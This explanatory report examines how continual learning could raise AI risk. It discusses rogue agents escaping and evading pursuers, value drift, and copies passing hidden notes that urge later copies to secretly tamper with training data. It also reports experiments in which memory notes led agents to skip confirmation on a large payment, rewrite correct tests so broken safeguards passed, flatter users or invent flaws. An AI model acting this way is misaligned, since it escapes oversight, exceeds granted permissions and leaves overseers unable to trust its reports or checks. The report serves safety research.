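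### Shallow adaptation and deep new skills

Nesov distinguishes two kinds of learning that could both be called continual learning. He thinks a model's original training on text gives it broad but shallow intelligence. Reinforcement learning gives it much deeper, creative ability, but only in the narrow skills developers choose to train. A model can therefore be superhuman at one kind of mathematics and mediocre at an office job.

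On this view, an AI could adapt to a new job at the shallow level. It would pick up the office's habits, make fewer mistakes and become much more useful, and it might replace enough workers to alarm the public and politicians. But it would not gain the deep skills that reinforcement learning produces. Nesov therefore expected that early continual learning could alert people to the approach of human-level AI without adding much to the danger of extinction or permanent loss of control. That danger would rise if AI systems could use reinforcement learning to train themselves in any deep skill they needed.

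Another commenter countered that even ordinary continual learning would let agents complete much longer projects. That matters for the fugitives, who might already have the skills for each task and only need to stop repeating mistakes. Nesov's distinction works better for dangers that depend on new science than for those that depend on sustained, reliable work.

The two kinds of learning could also be closer than they look. Nesov was judging by models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which are now about a year old, and he assumed that people would still choose the skills and set up the training. The agents in Kokotajlo's group would do that work themselves. If they succeeded, AI systems would acquire deep new skills even though each agent's weights were frozen. TasteVal suggests that current models can already improve training methods when someone gives them a clear score, so the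 missing part may be deciding what to train and checking that the training worked.

### Which scenarios need new skills?

A model can carry out short attacks and sabotage inside an AI developer with skills it learned in training. Developers testing for these dangers should therefore look more at what a model can do on its first attempt than at how quickly it improves.

The fugitive agents would face more unfamiliar work, such as earning money or keeping servers running without the owners' help. Skill files could help with tasks that give clear feedback, because one copy that learned to fix a failing server could pass the instructions to the rest. The group couldn't easily retrain its model, since that would take a lot of computing power. It would also struggle to learn stealth from experience, because it wouldn't know which of its methods investigators had already noticed. For stealth and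 any skill that required retraining, the fugitives would depend mostly on the training they had before they escaped.

Runaway AI research is the hardest case to judge. Frozen models can already design good experiments, which supports rating skill acquisition as helpful rather than required. The rating would be wrong if, as Byrnes expects, further progress depends on inventing concepts that neither the models nor their training could supply. TasteVal can't show whether it does, because even its human experts succeeded without inventing anything.

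Shallow adaptation could matter most for the gradual loss of human influence, because an AI can replace a clerk or a manager without inventing a science. It would give people a reason to hand many more of their decisions to AI, though Nesov may be right that it adds little to the danger of an AI seizing control by force.

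## Adaptation to opponents who change their behaviour

Practice helps most when the task stays the same. An agent that has learned to fix one failing server will probably find the next one similar. But a security team that has lost to an agent once will try to block the method it used. The agent then needs a new strategy, and the longer the contest lasts, the more it has to learn.

### Within one encounter and across several

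Adaptation to an opponent can happen within one encounter or across several. A tennis player adapts within an encounter when she notices in the first set that her opponent struggles with high balls and hits more of them in the second. Suppose he spends the next month practising high returns and they play again. She will do better in the rematch if she adapts across encounters, by remembering the first match and guessing what he learned from it.

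A frozen model can adapt within an encounter because its context window holds what the opponent has done so far. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) tested this with the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. Betrayal scores higher in any single round, but both players do better if they keep cooperating. Language models played against 240 classical strategies and did at least as well as the best of them. When an opponent changed strategy, the models detected the change within a few rounds and changed their own strategy. They were worse than people at adapting when the environment changed.

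An AI can adapt to opponents across encounters without changing its weights, as long as something else persists between them. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) describes an agent that negotiates repeatedly and uses the record of earlier negotiations to predict what the other side will do. Retraining the model after each negotiation would take too much data and be too slow. In *CATArena* (2025), coding agents write programs that play poker against each other, then revise them between tournaments. One agent learned from the tournament report that its program had won 10 times and the leader's 35 times. It read the leading programs and rewrote its own to respond to how opponents were betting.

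The baseline agent can therefore adapt in both ways to some extent. Weakness at adapting would matter less if an agent could find one strategy that worked whatever its opponents did.

### When a fixed strategy is enough

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. It is especially useful in a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. If the rules of such a game favour neither side, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy won't lose on average, whatever the opponent does (Brown and Sandholm, 2019).

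In rock-paper-scissors, with one point for a win and minus one for a loss, the equilibrium strategy is to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability. Any move the opponent makes will then win, lose and draw equally often, so an opponent can't gain by studying the player's habits.

Now suppose the player chooses rock 40% of the time, and paper and scissors 30% each. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock in 40% of rounds and loses to scissors in 30%, so the player's small bias leads to an average loss of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points a round, or about 100 points over a thousand rounds. The player could stop the loss by noticing it and changing strategy, or could have avoided it by using the equal mix from the start.

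In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move at random with equal probability is safe, but it never wins on average. Against someone who always plays rock, an adaptive player would switch to paper and win every round. But always playing paper is also predictable, and the opponent could start winning by switching to scissors.

In more complicated games, a fixed strategy can also win, because opponents make mistakes. The best-known example is Pluribus, a seven-year-old program by Brown and Sandholm that plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker and learned by playing against copies of itself. Computing its basic strategy took eight days and would have cost about $144 at the time. Pluribus searched for better moves during each hand, but it did not adjust to its opponents' habits. Before each move, it calculated how it would act with every hand it might hold, so that its bets wouldn't give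 away its cards.

Thirteen professionals, who had each won more than a million dollars at poker, played 10,000 hands against the program Pluribus over 12 days, five at a time. Each player kept the same alias throughout, so the professionals could study Pluribus's habits. Pluribus still won an average of 4.8 big blinds per hundred hands (a big blind is a compulsory opening bet), with a standard error of 2.5. Brown and Sandholm call this a very high win rate against such players.

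Pluribus had no guarantee of this result, because the guarantee for equilibrium strategies doesn't extend to games with more than two players. Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a spot on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing of the players is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If three players each work out a different equilibrium and take their own spot in it, two of them may end up side by side.

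Real conflicts depart further from the guarantee's conditions. They involve many parties, some with partly overlapping interests. Nobody has a complete list of the possible moves, since a company can replace its security system or call the police in the middle of the contest. One side may also start with an advantage, and the other side's best strategy may then only delay defeat. And the guarantee applies to an average over many rounds, so it is of little use to an agent that can't continue after one bad loss.

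Without the guarantee, opponents may eventually find a weakness. Brown and Sandholm note that AI systems had beaten top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, but people learned to beat these systems with experience.

### Superhuman Go programs with a lasting weakness

A clear example of a fixed strategy failing comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. This adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at a superhuman level, although training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

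The adversary lost to human amateurs and beat the Go program KataGo only by provoking strange blunders. An early version tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game. The researchers added a rule to prevent this and trained another adversary, which let KataGo form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. Human experts learned to use the same trick against several Go programs. KataGo did not get better at countering it from one game to the next.

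Retraining KataGo on the ring attack gave it only limited protection. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added examples of the attack to its training, and the retrained version never lost to the original adversary. The researchers then trained that adversary further, using 8% of the computing power used for the defence, and it won 92% of its games with a slight variation on the ring attack. A different adversary found a new kind of attack and won 91%.

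For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues simulated an arms race. They trained KataGo against an adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this nine times. The final KataGo almost always beat the adversaries it had trained against. A new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train KataGo, still won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. The adversary's win rate fell to 4% when KataGo searched 4,096, so the arms race had made attacks harder. The third defence, building a Go program with a different type of neural network, didn't remove the weakness either.

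Frozen weights are therefore only part of the problem. The retrained versions of KataGo learned from earlier encounters to resist particular attacks, but they did not learn what those attacks had in common. People, by contrast, can teach a beginner to avoid every variation of the ring trick. An agent that updated its weights after every defeat could have the same trouble if it learned equally narrow lessons.

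These were specialised programs, and the attackers could test as many moves as they liked on KataGo's own network. Language models can reason about why they lost, so they might generalise better.

### Language models against opponents who react

Language models have improved quickly at poker but are still predictable. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), each model played 5,000 two-player hands against a program that plays close to an equilibrium. GPT-4 lost 136 big blinds per hundred hands, about twice as many as it would have lost by folding every time. GPT-5.3, the best model and less than three years newer, lost 16. But in one common situation it re-raised only with its very best cards, so an observant opponent could have guessed what it held. The program doesn't adjust to its opponents, so the score doesn't show how much a model would lose to an opponent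 that exploited such habits.

Models also sometimes take actions that don't match their reasoning, which *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* calls a "knowing–doing" gap. *PokerSkill* (2026) reduces some of these weaknesses without any learning during play. It gives a model the relevant parts of a strategy guide written by human experts and limits it to reasonable moves. With this help, the model competed with programs that took millions of computing hours to train.

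*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can revise a failing plan, which a fixed guide doesn't test. In each of its 1,680 tournaments, two models wrote programs to compete in a game such as tank combat. After each of 15 rounds, the models received records of what had happened and could edit their programs. Their only memory of earlier rounds was what they had saved among the program files.

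Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model, won 71% of rounds overall, but less than a third of rounds after a loss and less than 15% after five losses in a row. Some of this drop is unsurprising, because a loss suggests that the opponent currently has the better program. But Yang and colleagues also found that models invented reasons for their defeats and changed their programs without checking whether the changes helped.

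Seeing the opponent's program didn't reliably solve this. In an extra test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked at its rival's code in 99% of rounds, and its win rate fell slightly. GPT-5 did so in only 13%, and its win rate rose by 7.8 percentage points.

Sonnet 4.5 also won no rounds against a program written by a human expert. Models have since become much better programmers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that an OpenAI system solved all five problems in a contest between some of the world's best competitive programmers. But those problems didn't change in response to its solutions, so the result is little evidence of whether models can recover from a defeat.

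*Poker Arena* (Singla, Garg and Singh, 2026) tested more directly whether memory helps from one encounter to the next. Models played 20-hand poker sessions with 1,000 chips each, some with notes from an earlier session and some without. With notes, GPT-5.4 averaged 115 more chips a session, while Kimi K2 averaged 109 fewer and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 43 fewer. There were only ten pairs of sessions per model, so all of these differences could be due to chance. Players' aliases also stayed the same only within a session, so a note about a particular player might have been useless in the next one.

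A model may also have trouble working out what its opponent expects. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) studied a version of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The seeker gains a point by choosing the same place as the hider and loses one by choosing the other. The opponents were programs that updated their predictions after every round, and the researchers could see exactly what each program expected.

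In one test, GPT-5.4 used the record of earlier rounds to estimate what its opponent expected, then chose a move. It chose the best move in 66.7% of decisions, and in 96.3% when the researchers told it what the opponent actually expected. In a separate test, its estimates were less accurate than always guessing 50%. Letting it keep notes on the game didn't consistently improve its predictions. These tests were small, with 54 decisions in the first, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

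The same game shows that adapting badly can be worse than not adapting. A player who chooses between the hiding places by flipping a coin breaks even on average against any opponent. Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, based its choices on predictions of what its opponent would do, and lost an average of 13 points as seeker and 16 as hider in 50-round matches against one of the more sophisticated programs.

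### A rogue deployment and its pursuers

The fugitive agents in the six-month example can't rely on flipping a coin, because their pursuers can change the game by patching a system or revoking access. A method may then stop working for every copy at once. Defenders can also share information, so a company that has never met the agents may already have defences based on what happened at the last three companies that dealt with them.

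The fugitives can also share information. If one copy left a note that a method no longer works, the others would know not to try it again. This requires good durable memory, but choosing what to try next requires an idea of what the searchers know and expect. Xie and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was much better at using that kind of information than at inferring it, and searchers have good reason to hide it.

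Frozen weights would also help the pursuers, because the developer would still have the same model as the fugitives and could run it in simulated pursuits as often as it liked, much as Wang and colleagues trained their adversary against a copy of KataGo. If the model was openly available, other defenders could do the same. Any weakness found this way might be present in every fugitive copy. The fugitives could not run copies of the security team. The simulations would be imperfect, though, since months of notes might lead the fugitives to behave differently from the developer's copy.

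Defenders can also learn lessons as narrow as KataGo's. A company that blocks only the exact method an agent used may remain vulnerable to a close variation. Real defenders are slow and don't always share what they know, so escaped agents might survive for some time with little adaptation if nobody searched very hard. This is consistent with METR's finding that agents of early 2026 could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not make them highly robust.

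Training before release could narrow the gap. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a program trained on two simplified forms of poker to exploit weak opponents while remaining competitive against equilibrium play. A developer could similarly train a language model on many contests with different opponents to adapt better within an encounter. With a good record of earlier encounters, the frozen model might also adapt from one encounter to the next.

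### Practising for a war that happens only once

In his comment on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Kokotajlo made an exception for winning a war, because a thousand copies can't practise in a thousand different wars. Human generals can't either, so they prepare by studying history and running exercises. The lack of practice would hurt AI more than it hurts people only if AI needed many more examples than a person does, as Kokotajlo assumed it might.

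Simulation could supply some of those examples. Pluribus got its strategy entirely from games against itself and beat professionals. But simulated poker has the same rules as real poker, while a simulated war depends on guesses about what each side would do, which weapons would work and who would join in. An agent could practise until it won every simulated war and still have learned mainly to exploit mistakes in the simulation.

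An AI trained in a perfect simulation can still have weaknesses. KataGo practised under the real rules of Go, but Tseng and colleagues suspect that its ring weakness survived because KataGo played only against itself.

More varied opponents may help. *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. Programs evolved against a single opponent each beat only about 28% of a collection of human-written programs. When each new program had to beat all the earlier winners, later programs did better against human-written programs they had never faced. But the human-written programs didn't change in response, as an enemy would.

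An agent might also learn from other kinds of conflict, such as commercial competition or computer security exercises, but skill doesn't always transfer even between opponents in the same game. Xie and colleagues trained a small model on records of hide-and-seek. Its average score as hider rose from −14.4 to −1.2 against one of the programs it had trained on, but was −14.7 against GPT-5.4, a new opponent. It scored slightly above zero as seeker against both. A frontier model with broader training might transfer its skills better.

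Kokotajlo's example also treats a war as a single event. A long war contains thousands of smaller contests, and copies fighting in different places could pool what they learned, as his group of agents would in ordinary work. The enemy would be learning too, so some of those lessons would soon be out of date. His exception is most convincing for one-time decisions, such as when to start the war or whether a neutral country will join it, and weaker for day-to-day fighting.

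### Speed, surprise and numbers

An agent that surprises its opponents doesn't need to adapt if its first attempt is enough, as it may be in a short attack. Once defenders know its method, the agent needs another they don't expect. A six-month project would probably need several such methods, each used against defenders who were more alert than before.

Speed lets an agent do more before its plan stops working. If a company takes a week to respond and the agent acts in minutes, the agent can do a great deal before anything changes. Thinking quickly also lets it consider more responses when something does change. But the agent can't use speed alone to learn what the searchers have secretly discovered or to regain access they have revoked.

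Having many copies helps if they do different things. In *Digital Red Queen*, the programs evolved against single opponents were individually weak, but 283 of the 294 human designs lost to or drew with at least one of them. A large group of agents could similarly cover many possibilities, even if no member ever changed its strategy. Copies of one model may choose different plans. Yang and colleagues found that a model's programs from separate tournaments grew less alike with each round, even against the same opponent.

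However, searchers may learn something about the remaining copies from each one they catch. Suppose a rogue deployment starts with 20 places to run, and searchers shut down 20% of those remaining each month. After six months, about five are left. If what the searchers learn lets them shut down 40% a month instead, only about one is left. The deployment could replace its losses, but new places of a kind the searchers already recognise would not last long. A large head start might therefore be enough for a project that takes a few weeks, but a six-month project would probably still need agents that could change their methods.

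## How learning after release can change behaviour and outdate safety tests

The fugitive agents in the six-month example were already trying to escape, so the risk depended on whether they were able to. Most agents don't start out with that goal. A company might release an agent that behaves well in every test, but four months later its notes or updated weights might make it do things it would have refused on the first day. A part of continual learning can therefore raise risk even if it adds little ability, because it can change what the agent tries to do. This matters most for sabotage inside an AI developer, where an agent already has the access it needs and lacks only a reason to abuse it.

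*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes three ways an agent's goals could change after release. The agent could learn from work its developer didn't choose, reflect on its goals and keep the conclusions, or pick up values from other copies of itself.

### Learning from work the developer did not choose

Before release, a developer decides what a model trains on, and can remove tasks that reward cheating and add examples of good behaviour. An agent that keeps training while it works learns to do well at whatever its users ask for. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this with how jobs change people. Someone who bills by the hour may become less honest about how they spend their time, and people in sales often get better at manipulating others. The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to help a simulated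 student with homework while avoiding the obvious signs of AI writing, so the agent practised concealment as part of an ordinary job.

Training a model on one kind of bad behaviour sometimes makes it behave badly in general. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and they can't yet reliably predict what will trigger it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that models also became less safe after training on data they had generated themselves, even though the data contained nothing explicitly unsafe.

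An agent's behaviour can change after release even if its weights are frozen. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested personal-assistant agents that learned from feedback by rewriting their own instructions, memory procedures or tools. Each agent had a twin that could not change itself. On 720 later tests, the self-changing agents completed 47.2% of the tasks and their twins 35.7%. But the self-changing agents behaved unsafely in 43.9% of the tests, and the twins never did. One agent, for example, had built a tool that hid private details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default.

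The twins' perfect record partly reflects the researchers' search procedure, which favoured tests the twins passed. Each kind of agent made 3,435 attempts during the search, and the failure rates across all of them were 32% and 24%. The search also targeted failures in the self-changing agents, so even these rates don't measure how common such failures are in normal use.

### Reflection whose conclusions last

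Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, made an early version of the second argument in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (April 2025). He points out that an agent applies its goals using what it believes about the world, so a new belief can change its behaviour even if its goals stay the same. For example, a child may become a vegetarian after learning that meat comes from killing animals. Similarly, if an agent trained to be helpful and honest towards people concludes that some AIs are people and stores that conclusion, it might start protecting other AIs from the companies that run them.

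Persistent knowledge could therefore affect an agent's values as well as its competence. The memory that stores the right folder for a report could also store a belief about whose interests count. Herd would like developers to block learning that changes values, but he doubts that they can separate it neatly from the learning that makes an agent useful.

An agent may also think about its goals directly. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists several things that could prompt this. Two goals may conflict, as when the most helpful answer would not be the most honest. The agent may face a situation where nobody has worked out what people would want. Some developers also encourage reflection. Anthropic, for example, writes in its constitution for Claude that it hopes the model will examine its values and come to endorse them.

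One possible result is what AI researcher Richard Ngo calls value systematization, in which an agent begins to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Some people move this way from everyday morality to utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise welfare. That may lead them to care more about animals, which many would welcome, but an extreme version concerned only with ending suffering could recommend mass murder.

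An agent with durable memory can save a conclusion about its values and build on it later. Herd calls one possible outcome "value crystallization", in which the agent's beliefs and values settle into a stable and coherent set. He thinks that this could be good or bad for alignment, and that it is hard to predict which values the agent would end up with. His evidence from real systems was thin, consisting mainly of scattered reports of chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive.

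In a small survey by the team behind the 2026 post on the three routes, eight of the nine AI safety researchers who answered the question expected language-model agents that learn continually to reflect on their goals. Only three of the seven who answered a second question expected reflection to cause significant drift in the goals of early transformative agents, meaning roughly those that could do most of the world's full-time jobs by themselves. One respondent thought that an agent with a single clear goal had less reason to reflect and end up with a different one. Another compared predicting these agents' motives to predicting human cultural evolution.

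The group disagreed about most other things too. All the answers fell on the same side of the midpoint for only three of the 18 questions that asked for a number. Five of seven respondents thought continual learners probably would not be widespread within three years, while four of six thought the first transformative AIs would probably be continual learners. The team describes the survey as fairly low-effort, and the respondents were commenting on an earlier draft of the team's arguments.

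### Values that spread between copies

The third route requires shared memory, or weight updates that reach many copies. Alex Mallen argues in Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* that some values would spread through such channels better than others. For example, a copy of an agent that comes to believe future copies should resist replacement can get what it wants only if later copies agree, so it has a reason to leave them a persuasive note. A copy that comes to prefer short file names has no particular reason to convert others. Values that lead copies to seek long-term influence could therefore become common even if very few copies held them at first, and Mallen thinks many such values are dangerous.

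His own example starts with a sympathetic motive, in which a copy dislikes how its developer treats AI systems. It occasionally leaves a note, in a form people can't read, urging later copies to care about this. Over many sessions, the concern grows strong enough to motivate later copies to take power over the company, for instance by secretly tampering with the training data for future models. An agent that rarely misbehaved at release would now misbehave consistently.

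Mallen called the risk speculative because nobody had seen a clear case of it. Researchers have since produced cases on purpose. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) used prompts to give agents misaligned values. In 18% of runs, a later, unaltered copy read the first agent's notes and acted on them.

But an AI that wants to spread a value may not succeed. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) used a search procedure to make ideas better at spreading, then studied how agents passed them to each other in messages and files. Harmful ideas, such as the supremacy of AI over humans, spread less well than benign ones, such as a love of whales. Frontier models were less susceptible, with some exceptions, and a brief warning in an agent's instructions prevented nearly all spread. The ideas also changed as agents retold them. A claim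 that AI agents depend on American civilisation became a remark about the type of computer they were running on.

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the risk is "real but currently limited". Under their simple threshold for growth, an idea that a carrier passes on in 20% of its encounters will tend to spread only if each carrier meets more than five other agents. Shared memory could make that threshold much easier to reach, because every copy that opens the store might read the same note.

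### When a harmless request becomes a rule

Behaviour can also change when an agent applies an old instruction too widely, even if it acquires no new values. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested this in six frontier models: GPT-5.6 and five versions of Claude. Each model first did a harmless task and wrote a note about it. The researchers then opened a new session with a different task and loaded the note, the full transcript of the earlier session, or nothing. The weights stayed the same throughout.

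In one experiment, a user asked the agent to do a minor chore, such as deleting a to-do file, and told it not to bother asking for confirmation. Later tasks had much higher stakes. In one, the agent had to apply settings for a payment run that would have sent about $1.2 million to an unverified account. Claude Sonnet 4.6 avoided the unsafe action in all ten runs without memory, but applied the settings in all ten when it had a note from an earlier deletion. Although the chores all involved programming, the notes affected everyday tasks about as much as programming tasks.

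In a second experiment, users asked for kindness or for strict criticism. After a user going through a hard time had asked for kindness, Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the user's poem to a better one in 55% of later comparisons, up from 21%. After a user had complained about feedback that missed errors, Claude Opus 4.7 claimed to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

The third experiment involved software tests, which are short programs that check whether other code works. Over ten sessions, the agents repaired outdated tests, so changing the test was the right thing to do. They then came across broken safeguards with correct tests that caught the fault. One was a permission check that gave an unknown role administrator rights. Agents with notes from the earlier repairs often rewrote the test so that the broken safeguard passed.

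| Claude model | Acted without asking, no memory | Acted without asking, with note | Hid a broken safeguard, no memory | Hid a broken safeguard, with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Under 1% | 79% | 11% | 78% |
| Opus 4.7 | Under 1% | 58% | 12% | 77% |
| Sonnet 5 | 11% | 39% | 3% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 1% | 16% | 5% | 41% |
| Fable 5 | 1% | 5% | 0% | 5% |

The first pair of figures is for everyday tasks, on which Fable 5, the strongest of the five models, did much better than the others. On a benchmark of programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, Fable 5's cheating rate was 18% without memory and 19% with notes, while Opus 4.8's rose from 29% to 74%. But counting only the runs it finished, Fable 5's cheating rate rose from 22% to 34%. After requests for strict criticism, it also claimed to find flaws in 54% of sound arguments.

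An overseer who read the notes would have missed some of this. Most of the notes about confirmation were broader than what the user had said, typically turning a single permission into a standing rule. But even notes that a judge rated as fairly narrow led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest. GPT-5.6 usually wrote narrower notes than the Claude models, but its rate of hiding broken safeguards still rose from 36% to 96%. Full transcripts, which don't broaden what the user said, also made some models less safe, though usually by less than notes did.

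Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, found a similar effect in all eight models they tested. Memories of a user's impatience or thrift changed the settings agents chose for their tools in tasks where those traits were irrelevant.

Liang and colleagues designed their tasks to provoke these failures, so the rates don't measure how often they would happen in real use. The agents also hadn't acquired a hostile goal. But people who rely on an agent to stop and ask before doing something irreversible could lose that protection because of one offhand remark, and wouldn't know until the agent acted.

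### Whether risk grows as memory accumulates

An agent that has worked for six months will have far more in its memory than one note. If it makes more mistakes each week, the growing memory may be the cause, but the work may also have become harder. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Remembering More, Risking More*, which used the emails of an employee at Enron, the American energy company, from the months before it collapsed. Violations, such as revealing private information, accumulated as the agent worked through the mailbox, but they also accumulated for an agent with no memory, because the emails were becoming more frequent and more sensitive.

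To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers stopped after every 200 interactions and saved a copy of what the agent had stored. They tested each copy on the same 40 requests, and the agent could not add anything to its memory during the test. They gave the same requests to an agent with no memory. A failure counted only if the agent with memory failed, the one without memory didn't, and the unsafe content came from something in memory:

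memory-caused failure rate = failures that occur only with memory ÷ all test requests

For example, if an agent failed 14 of the 40 requests with memory, and also failed 4 of those 14 without it, the rate would be at most 10 ÷ 40, or 25%.

The rate generally rose as memory grew, but by very different amounts across the eight memory designs tested. Designs that searched widely through old records reached about 30–50% in simulations of a medical practice and a university registrar's office. A design that favoured recent records mostly stayed at 10–20%. The rate still rose when the researchers shuffled the order of the earlier interactions, so the increase came mainly from what the agent had stored rather than the order of events.

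Some failures were simple mix-ups, such as using one patient's records to answer another patient, while others came from summaries. One system stored that two employees would receive £15,000 and £25,000 in severance pay, then summarised this as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, a figure that appeared in none of the emails.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that work directly on a user's computer. They filled the agents' memory with up to 20,000 tokens of routine notes, and the agents became more likely to expose passwords and similar credentials in all seven combinations of model and software. The agents' output never described what they were doing as unsafe. The rates in the office results are high because those tests used requests that had already caused trouble in a pilot. A random sample of requests showed the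 same upward trend at lower rates.

This means durable memory can make an agent less dependable, including a rogue one. Growing records could make escaped agents careless with their own secrets as well as other people's.

### Why a test before release goes out of date

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) stresses that testing before release depends heavily on frozen weights. Frozen weights ensure that people use the same model that testers examined, so the results stay valid until the next version. Like filtering training data, this testing happens before the model is used, and it offers less protection if use can change the model.

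The Oxford essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its tests and then updates its weights after every conversation. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting such flaws. Other users push back when it refuses a request, many of them with good reasons, so it learns to refuse less often. It might also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously during them. After six months, the original report no longer describes the model people are using.

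Testing more often would help, but it takes time and money. At Cursor's fastest pace, a week-long safety review would be more than 30 versions out of date by the time it finished. Mallen adds that a company's testers may already be busy with its next model. A model that learns from everything it does might also learn from the tests, and get better at passing them without becoming safer.

The Oxford essay treats text memory as a different case, because the weights don't change and someone can delete a harmful document. This is an advantage, since removing all of an agent's notes restores the model that the testers approved. A developer who has kept a copy of the old weights can restore those too, but doing so discards everything the model has learned since, including useful lessons. Safety training is stored in the same weights, so further learning can overwrite it.

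However, text notes can outdate a test. The models in *The Memory Trap* had the same weights before and after they wrote their notes. A test of Opus 4.7 without memory would have found that it almost always asked before taking a dangerous step, but this was no longer true once it had a note. Testers therefore need to examine the model together with its memory.

Developers can test an agent with its accumulated memory fairly easily once that memory exists. The method of Al-Tawaha and colleagues uses a saved copy of the memory that the agent can't add to, which also prevents the agent from learning from the test. Testing is much harder before release. A developer could write an artificial memory as large as a real one, but Mallen doubts that it would contain the same long chains of cause and effect. In a real memory, a note from March might shape a decision in April, which shapes another note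 in May, and some values may become common only after many such steps.

### Who is responsible for a model that has changed

Continual learning can outdate laws as well as tests. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) explains that some rules treat an AI model as a finished product. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply certain duties only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which is a rough measure of what a model can do. That measure becomes less reliable if a model can gain abilities during use. Similarly, a required audit might find that a model can't help with biological weapons, but the model could then spend a year learning in a university laboratory. There might eventually be at least as many different models as users.

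Learning after release would also make it harder to decide who should pay for harm. Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, imagines a developer that takes effective steps to stop its model from discriminating by race. A software company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent unintentionally teaches it to discriminate through daily use. The insurance agent caused the change but may have had no way to foresee it. The developer knows the most about such risks but no longer controls what the model learns, and the software company is somewhere in between.

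AI companies are natural targets for regulation because they now have both the expertise and the control over their models. Continual learning would move some of that control to users without giving them the expertise. Regulating companies' conduct instead of their models wouldn't fully solve this problem, because a model could change in important ways after the company had done its part. Regulators might then want to limit how developers let their models change, or to monitor individual copies continuously, which could invade users' privacy.

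Wilf-Townsend writes about models whose weights change, and he says the problem may never arise or may be benign. But text notes could already raise a similar question about responsibility. In the payment example, one employee might have told the agent not to ask about a file, and another might have approved the payment run without knowing about that conversation. The developer would have supplied the memory tool, and the employer would have connected the agent to its accounts. Responsibility is easier to assign if a company runs the updates itself, as Cursor does.

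### What might keep behaviour stable

One reply to these worries is that overseers can search readable memory for hidden plans and spreading values. An honest agent that remembers its past actions could also explain them better. One commenter on the 2026 post suggested that what an agent chooses to remember might reveal its values more reliably than what it says.

Reading the notes alone has limits, since narrow and innocent notes also led to unsafe actions. Comparing a memory with the current request seems to work better. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that checks what an agent has retrieved for a request and predicts, before the agent answers, whether it will cause a failure. The monitor caught 97–98% of the failures in the two simulated offices, but it also raised many false alarms. Liang and colleagues suggest that agents should record who gave a permission and for what task,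 and that the software should ask the user before an agent takes an irreversible step based on a remembered preference.

Developers could also limit how far an agent may move from the version they tested. The Oxford essay proposes measurable limits on drift, logs of what the model has learned, and automatic retesting when the model has changed too much. *SafeAnchor* (2026) describes a method of this kind for weight updates. After each round of training on a new subject, it measures how often the model refuses 200 harmful requests. If the rate has fallen too far, it runs a short extra round of training to try to restore it. If the original refusal rate was 90% and the tolerance was 5% of that rate, the repair would begin once the rate fell below 85.5%. This would catch a model that had begun to comply with more harmful requests, but probably not one whose goals had changed while it still refused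 them.

*In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes a way to keep weight updates inside a mathematically proven boundary. It names "loss of certification" as the main drawback of learning after release, because all the test reports and approvals refer to one exact set of weights. But even small changes to the weights could alter behaviour, so limiting them doesn't by itself guarantee that the old safety tests still apply.

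A third reply is that a model's character may be sturdy enough to survive further learning. Developers use character training to give models a consistent personality and stable values. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* expresses cautious optimism that character training will improve until even a lot of further training can't easily override its effects. Developers could also add a little character training every day before returning an updated model to service, and could correct new kinds of misbehaviour soon after they appear. It is unclear, though, whether methods that teach a model new skills well would be equally good at keeping it aligned.

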